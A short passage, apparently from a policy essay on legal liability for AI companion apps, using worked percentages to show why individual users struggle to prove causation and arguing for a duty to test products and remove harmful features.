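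Individual users would still struggle to prove their claims, because plaintiffs in most civil cases must show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 12% of a companion's users and 5% of similar non-users come to think much less of their friends. The companion then accounts for 7 of every 12 cases among users, or 58%, which might be enough. If the figures are 6% and 5%, it accounts for only one case in six, and hardly any user could prove that the companion caused theirs. On a platform with 20 million users, the companion would still have harmed about 200,000 people. A duty to test products and remove harmful features could protect them without anyone having to identify them.
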